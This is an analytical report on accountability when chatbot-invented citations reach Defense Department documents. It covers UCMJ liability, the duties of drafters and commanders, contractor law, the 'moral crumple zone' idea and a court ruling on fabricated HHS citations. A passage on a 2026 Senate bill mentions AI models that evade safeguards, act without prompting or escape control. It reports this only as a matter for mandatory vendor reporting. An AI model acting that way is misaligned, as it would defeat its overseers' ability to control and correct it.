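The person responsible for a fabrication in an approved product could be the one who should have checked the claim, the one who has to explain how it got through, the one who faces punishment, or the one who has to repair the harm. These can be four different people. The official texts on generative AI mostly call users "responsible" or "accountable" without specifying which sense applies.

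If a general signs the spare-parts memorandum and the journal article it cites turns out not to exist, the general has to explain the memorandum to the people who relied on it and should withdraw it. This responsibility doesn't make the general guilty of an offense, and checking footnotes may never have been part of the general's job.

The table shows how the four senses apply to everyone involved in producing such a memorandum. The tool owner is the office that runs the software, and the vendor is the company that makes the model.

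| Role | Duty to check | Duty to explain | Liability to punishment | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Yes, under the service guidance | What the model wrote and which sources they opened | For a knowing falsehood or a neglected duty | Correct the text |
| Supervisor | If a local rule or practice assigns one | What their approval covered | The same, for their own conduct | Recheck the drafter's other recent work |
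| Releasing official | If a local rule or practice assigns one | Why the product went out | The same, for their own conduct | Withdraw or correct the product and tell its readers |
| Commander | To arrange for checks | Why staff had so little time or help | For neglecting command duties | Reconsider decisions based on the product |
| Tool owner | To test the software | What the tests found | For neglecting the tests | Warn users or restrict the tool |
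| Vendor | As its contract requires | What it knew about the model | Contract remedies, or penalties for fraud | Fix the model, or pay if the contract provides for it |

The official texts give the least attention to repairing the harm a fabrication has caused. ODNI has a policy on recalling intelligence reports, but the services' AI guidance concentrates on what users do before release. If budget staff have already moved money because of a false citation, correcting the footnote won't reverse the transfer.

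### What a signature proves

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members, signing a document that contains false information from an AI tool does not automatically make the signer liable. *Generative AI at the DoW*, a guide for defense staff by the law firm Tully Legal, states the common view that it does: "it's your signature on that paper. That means you are liable."

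Article 107 of the code covers false official statements. According to the statute, *10 U.S.C. § 907*, it applies to a person who "with intent to deceive" signs a false official document "knowing it to be false", or who knowingly makes any other false official statement. MC Military Law's *Article 107 False Official Statements* breaks this into four elements that a prosecutor must prove:

- The accused signed the document or made the statement.
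- It was false in some particular.
- The accused knew at the time that it was false.
- The accused intended to deceive.

A signature proves only the first element, and the nonexistence of the cited article proves the second. A signer who honestly believed the article existed has not broken Article 107, however careless that belief was. Even recklessness is not enough, according to Jordan UCMJ Law's *UCMJ Article 107*. The statute's wording supports this reading, though defense lawyers have an interest in stressing it.

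The article also covers "any other" false official statement, so a person can violate it without signing the document. A major who knowingly puts an invented study into a draft, for example, could be guilty even if only the general signs it.

Carelessness falls under Article 92, which covers violating a general order or regulation, failing to obey another lawful order, and dereliction of duty (Department of Defense, *Updated Arts. 92 & 93 (Part IV)*, 2015). *Brief on Behalf of the United States* (Bairos, Payne and Talcott, 2026) quotes the current test for dereliction, which requires that the accused had a duty, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed in it willfully, through neglect, or through inefficiency with no reasonable excuse. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would in similar circumstances. In *United States v. Blanks*, the U.S. Court of Appeals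 for the Armed Forces, the highest military court, confirmed that negligence is enough for a conviction. Negligent dereliction carries a maximum of three months' confinement, compared with five years for a false official statement.

A careless signer can face a charge under Article 92 only if checking was that signer's duty. Signing without asking is good evidence of neglect if the office's rules require the releasing official to confirm that somebody opened every source, but not if the signature only approves a decision, such as moving stock.

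Tully Legal's claim is more accurate outside a courtroom. A commander can reprimand officers, give them a poor evaluation or remove them from a post without proving a crime. The person who signed the document is the obvious one to start with, and also has to answer questions about it. But the firm addresses its warning partly to a "GS-13 in acquisitions", a civilian grade, and the military code rarely applies to civilian employees.

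### Specific and vague duties

*United States v. Nelson*, an Air Force case unrelated to AI, shows how a skipped review can lead to a conviction. A staff sergeant in Florida inspected food facilities and filed the results. According to McCall (2025), her supervisor found five inspections marked complete without the required review. A court-martial convicted the sergeant of negligent dereliction for those five entries and for failing to update files. It acquitted her of another dereliction charge and of two charges of making a false official statement. Her sentence was a reprimand.

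The case reached a court-martial partly because the sergeant refused nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander handles a minor offense without a trial. She had also admitted to a superior that she wasn't doing her work because of a conflict with her supervisor, which made the neglect easier to prove than it would be in most offices. The Air Force's appeals court upheld the conviction in October 2025, in an opinion that does not bind later courts. In March 2026, the government was still defending the conviction before the highest military court, in a dispute over what the judge should have told the panel.

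The duty in this case was narrow. Bairos and colleagues quote the charge that the sergeant marked inspections as complete "without review" by a particular technical sergeant, although her instructions required that review. In *36 M.J. 415* (1993), the U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld findings that a lieutenant had neglected similarly concrete tasks, which were to post road guides in pairs and to obtain a roster of the people he was posting. In both cases, a court could compare the accused's actions with what was required.

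"Distrust and verify" is harder to enforce. The Army and Marine texts use "should", so a drafter who ignores this guidance has probably not disobeyed an order. A dereliction charge is still possible, since a duty can come from a regulation, a local procedure or a custom of the service. But a defense lawyer would ask what the duty was. Jordan UCMJ Law's *UCMJ Article 92* advises asking whether an order was unambiguous and whether a duty was documented or only informally expected. In *United States v. Branson*, a U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals case, an airman convicted of negligent dereliction argued that the charge was unconstitutionally vague.

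A drafter who asked a second chatbot about a citation could claim to have verified it. The prosecutor would have to argue that a reasonably prudent officer does more. That argument should succeed if the cited article doesn't exist, because almost any careful officer would look for it. It is less likely to succeed if the citation is to a real regulation that covers the wrong kind of stock, since a prudent officer new to supply rules might miss the problem. Office custom could also help the defense if nobody there ever opened sources.

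Training also affects whether someone is derelict. Under the rules that McCall applies, people are not derelict if they fail through ineptitude rather than neglect. The standard example is a recruit who tries earnestly in rifle training but still fails to qualify. Courts consider the duty, the person's abilities and training, and the circumstances. Ineptitude might therefore be a defense for a captain who honestly tried to check the draft but had never learned that chatbots invent sources, though not for one who took the course and then skipped the check.

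A rule such as "open every cited source and confirm that it supports the sentence" removes most of these arguments. It also protects careful staff, who can show that they followed it.

### Civilian employees, contractors and reports to Congress

An agency can suspend, demote or remove a civilian employee for careless work without proving intent to deceive, although a falsification charge requires it. The agency has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than at a court-martial. Eligible employees can appeal a serious penalty to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board considers, among other factors, how clearly the employee was on notice of the rule, so a vague instruction can weaken the case against a civilian too.

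A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies to service members, civilian employees and contractors. Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a federal matter faces up to five years in prison in most cases. The law applies more narrowly to statements to Congress, but it covers documents that a law or regulation requires someone to submit, including the yearly reports that staff now draft on GenAI.mil.

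A civilian who sends Congress a delivery time without noticing that the model invented it has not committed this crime, but one who notices that the depot sent no figure and leaves the model's number in place may have. Retained prompts could help to prove what the civilian knew.

Contractors who write reports for the department can be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard of the truth, so recklessness can be enough against a contractor, though it is not enough against an officer under Article 107. For example, a company might certify that it verified every source in a study, as its contract requires, and bill for the work without having opened any of them. If the false certification was material to the payment, the company could owe three times the government's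 losses, plus penalties. The government can usually also make a contractor redo defective work at no extra charge.

The model's vendor sells access to software, not the finished report, so its liability for an invented citation depends mostly on what it promised about accuracy. If it promised only a working service, the department has little basis for a claim.

### One false citation in three versions

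Suppose an Army major uses a chatbot to draft the spare-parts memorandum, and it cites a fabricated 2024 depot study as finding that an earlier move of stock cut delays by 14 percent. The office's written rule requires the drafter to open every cited source and initial a source list. A colonel supervises the major, and a general releases the memorandum.

| What the major did | Major | Colonel | General |
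|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the study did not exist | Article 107, and willful dereliction | Liable if the colonel also knew | Must explain and withdraw |
| Skipped the required check | Negligent dereliction; Article 107 if the major initialed the list to deceive | Liable for neglecting any duty to examine the list | Must explain and withdraw |
| Checked reasonably and was deceived | Must explain; no offense | Must explain; no offense | Must explain and withdraw |

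The major who knows the citation is fabricated has looked for the study, found nothing, and kept the citation because it strengthens the case. The colonel's approval is no defense, since the major deceived the colonel too. If the colonel knew and told the major to keep the citation, both could face charges. The general, who signed in good faith, has committed no offense but still has to withdraw the false memorandum.

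The major who skips the check believes the study is real, so citing it does not violate Article 107, but initialing the source list might. By initialing, the major states that they opened the study, and they know whether they did. If they initialed the list so that the colonel would believe the check had taken place, a prosecutor could have evidence of both the knowledge and the intent that were missing from the citation. A signature under a source list is therefore much stronger evidence than one under a memorandum, because the signer is vouching for their own conduct. This may also make staff reluctant to accept such lists.

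Responsibility in this case depends mostly on what the colonel did. If the colonel approves the memorandum without asking for the list, the major has still neglected a duty, and the colonel may have too. But if the colonel has the authority to waive the rule and tells the major to skip the list because the general wants the paper by noon, the major has hardly neglected a duty, and the colonel is responsible for taking the risk.

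The major who is deceived finds a copy of the study in the department's archive, opens it and confirms the 14 percent. Months later, somebody discovers that another officer had asked a chatbot for the study and filed the result without checking it. The major took reasonable care, and the source list makes it easy to explain what happened, but the office still has to correct the memorandum and remove the study from the archive. The officer who filed the study is in the same position as the major who skipped the check, but may have broken no specific rule, because an office that checks citations before release may have no rule for what goes into the archive.

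### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. Elish points out that managers had ignored filter problems for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

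The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a less clear case. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that the design of automated flight left them poorly placed to use it.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients severe overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the machine before the accidents became widely known. Elish concludes that the nearest person is most likely to take the blame soon after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has investigated the system.

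The same could easily happen after a fabrication scandal. Under the services' rules the user is accountable, so an agency could discipline the drafter and announce that it had dealt with the problem without changing the model or the deadlines. In the ship case, an early account could have blamed the analyst who trusted the chatbot and looked no further.

Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Military courts offer some protection from unfair blame, since they require proof of knowledge or neglect. A reprimand or a lost promotion needs less proof, and news coverage may influence whom commanders blame.

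The analogy is also limited because a drafter can usually look for a journal article, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level. A drafter who had the time and a library account but didn't look had control over the outcome and is not a crumple zone. The term better fits a supervisor with 60 claims to check in 20 minutes, or a reviewer who may not see the original reporting behind an intelligence assessment.

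### The case for holding users accountable

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the "Responsible" principle, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for "the development, deployment, and use" of AI.

There are good reasons to assign responsibility to the user first. Software can't be court-martialed or pressured to do better. The user is also well placed to check the output. In the flight experiments, people who felt accountable were more likely to check. Spreading responsibility widely also makes it harder to hold anyone to account when dozens of people contributed to a failure, which Elish, citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls the "problem of many hands."

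None of this requires the user to carry all the responsibility. The principle covers development and deployment as well as use, so it also applies to the officials who choose a model, test it and offer it to staff. The phrase "appropriate levels" suggests that the care an organization can demand depends on the situation.

A fair division would hold users responsible for the checks they had the time, knowledge and access to make. Whoever withheld the time, knowledge or access is responsible for the remaining checks. A drafter has no excuse for ignoring a citation that takes two minutes to look up. If the citation is to a restricted report that the drafter cannot open, a reviewer with access needs to check it.

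### Leaders who set deadlines and choose tools

Under the Army's command policy, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They must explain and correct a subordinate's mistake, and they can lose their posts over it, but this responsibility does not make them guilty of the subordinate's offense. To prove dereliction by a commander, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander neglected a duty of command, such as supervising the staff properly.

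Deadlines affect how much care a court can expect from the drafter. Suppose a commander asks at 10 a.m. for a report with sixty citations by noon. At ten minutes per source, the drafter has time to open only twelve. The test for neglect is what a prudent person would have done in similar circumstances, and nobody could have opened all sixty. But the drafter could still have checked the riskiest claims first or cut those that nobody could confirm.

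The commander shares responsibility for the other 48 citations, at least for explaining and correcting any errors in them. It matters whether the commander knew the deadline left too little time to check them. A commander may honestly believe that the software has made checking quick, especially after hearing officials describe 200-hour reports written in five hours. If the drafter says nothing, the commander has no reason to extend the deadline.

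The drafter could settle much of the question of responsibility by writing "Sources 13 to 60 not opened" at the top of the draft. A commander who then releases the report has chosen to accept the risk and can hardly blame the drafter. If the commander deletes the line to make readers think someone checked every source, Article 107 could apply to the commander.

Leaders who choose tools also share responsibility. When the department puts a model on GenAI.mil, users can reasonably assume that someone has tested it for ordinary office work. If tests showed that the model often invents citations and the tool owner warned no one, a drafter who trusted it would be less at fault, but would still be expected to look up the sources.

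One argument against extending blame this far is that every deadline involves a trade-off, and commanders who feared discipline for each error might set no firm deadlines or forbid the software. A reasonable limit is to hold leaders responsible for what they knew or could easily have found out, such as how many hours a full check would take.

### What the October 2026 bill would add

Vendors know things about their models that drafters and commanders do not. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more to share more of this information (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules.

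The companies would report on their security practices, who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and any theft or sabotage. They would also report cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or otherwise behaved in "concerning" ways. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct, counted from when they realized it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

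An invented footnote would probably not count as any of these, since the bill is mainly about spies, theft and models that escape control. But the secretary could define "concerning" behavior to include a sharp rise in fabrications after an update. The tool owner would then learn of the problem within about a week and could warn users. An owner who knew and didn't warn them would share the blame for later fabrications. As Vincent describes it, the bill doesn't change who checks or signs a document.

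Congress was already considering related proposals. On June 2, Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on the department's secure and accountable use of AI. According to PolicyRisk's *S4656*, the bill sets the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for reporting certain AI incidents and has no cosponsors. That month, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would have the department issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on reducing insider threats.

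### When the agency loses its decision

A false citation can also endanger the decision it supports, no matter who added the citation. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published funding notices for a teenage pregnancy prevention program. The notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", an approach based on understanding how a healthy body works. On August 19, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the new policy likely unlawful. *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS and its employees and agents from carrying out the policy until a final ruling.

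The notices cited studies in support of body literacy, but the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims. Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though he did not find that HHS had used AI. According to a declaration that the plaintiffs submitted, nobody could find five of the seven articles as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals.

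Besides the citation problems, Cooper found that key terms were too vague to follow, that several requirements conflicted with the evidence, and that HHS had changed course without explaining why. The policy would probably have been in trouble even if all seven citations had been genuine, so the ruling, which is preliminary, does not establish that one invented article is enough to overturn a decision. The case was still open on September 1, with no notice of appeal, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

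Cooper considered whether HHS had acted reasonably and explained itself, not who wrote or approved the footnotes, so the agency as a whole bore the consequences. At the hearing, its lawyer offered milder readings of some requirements. Cooper rejected them because they came from "counsel, not the agency", and courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. The same principle would presumably stop an agency from replacing invented studies with real ones after someone sues. Correcting a document after release may therefore be too late to save the decision, which is a strong reason to check it beforehand.

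The plaintiffs also got only part of what they wanted. HHS could not award money under the new policy, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to restore the grants HHS had already ended, because it was unsure it had the power to do so.

Some defense decisions, including many about contracts, the environment and military records, face the same kind of lawsuit. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which Cooper applied, exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime. Courts also seldom review reports to Congress, because these do not decide anyone's rights, and an internal memorandum about spare parts is unlikely to reach a judge. For most products that defense staff write with generative AI, no court will check whether the cited sources exist.
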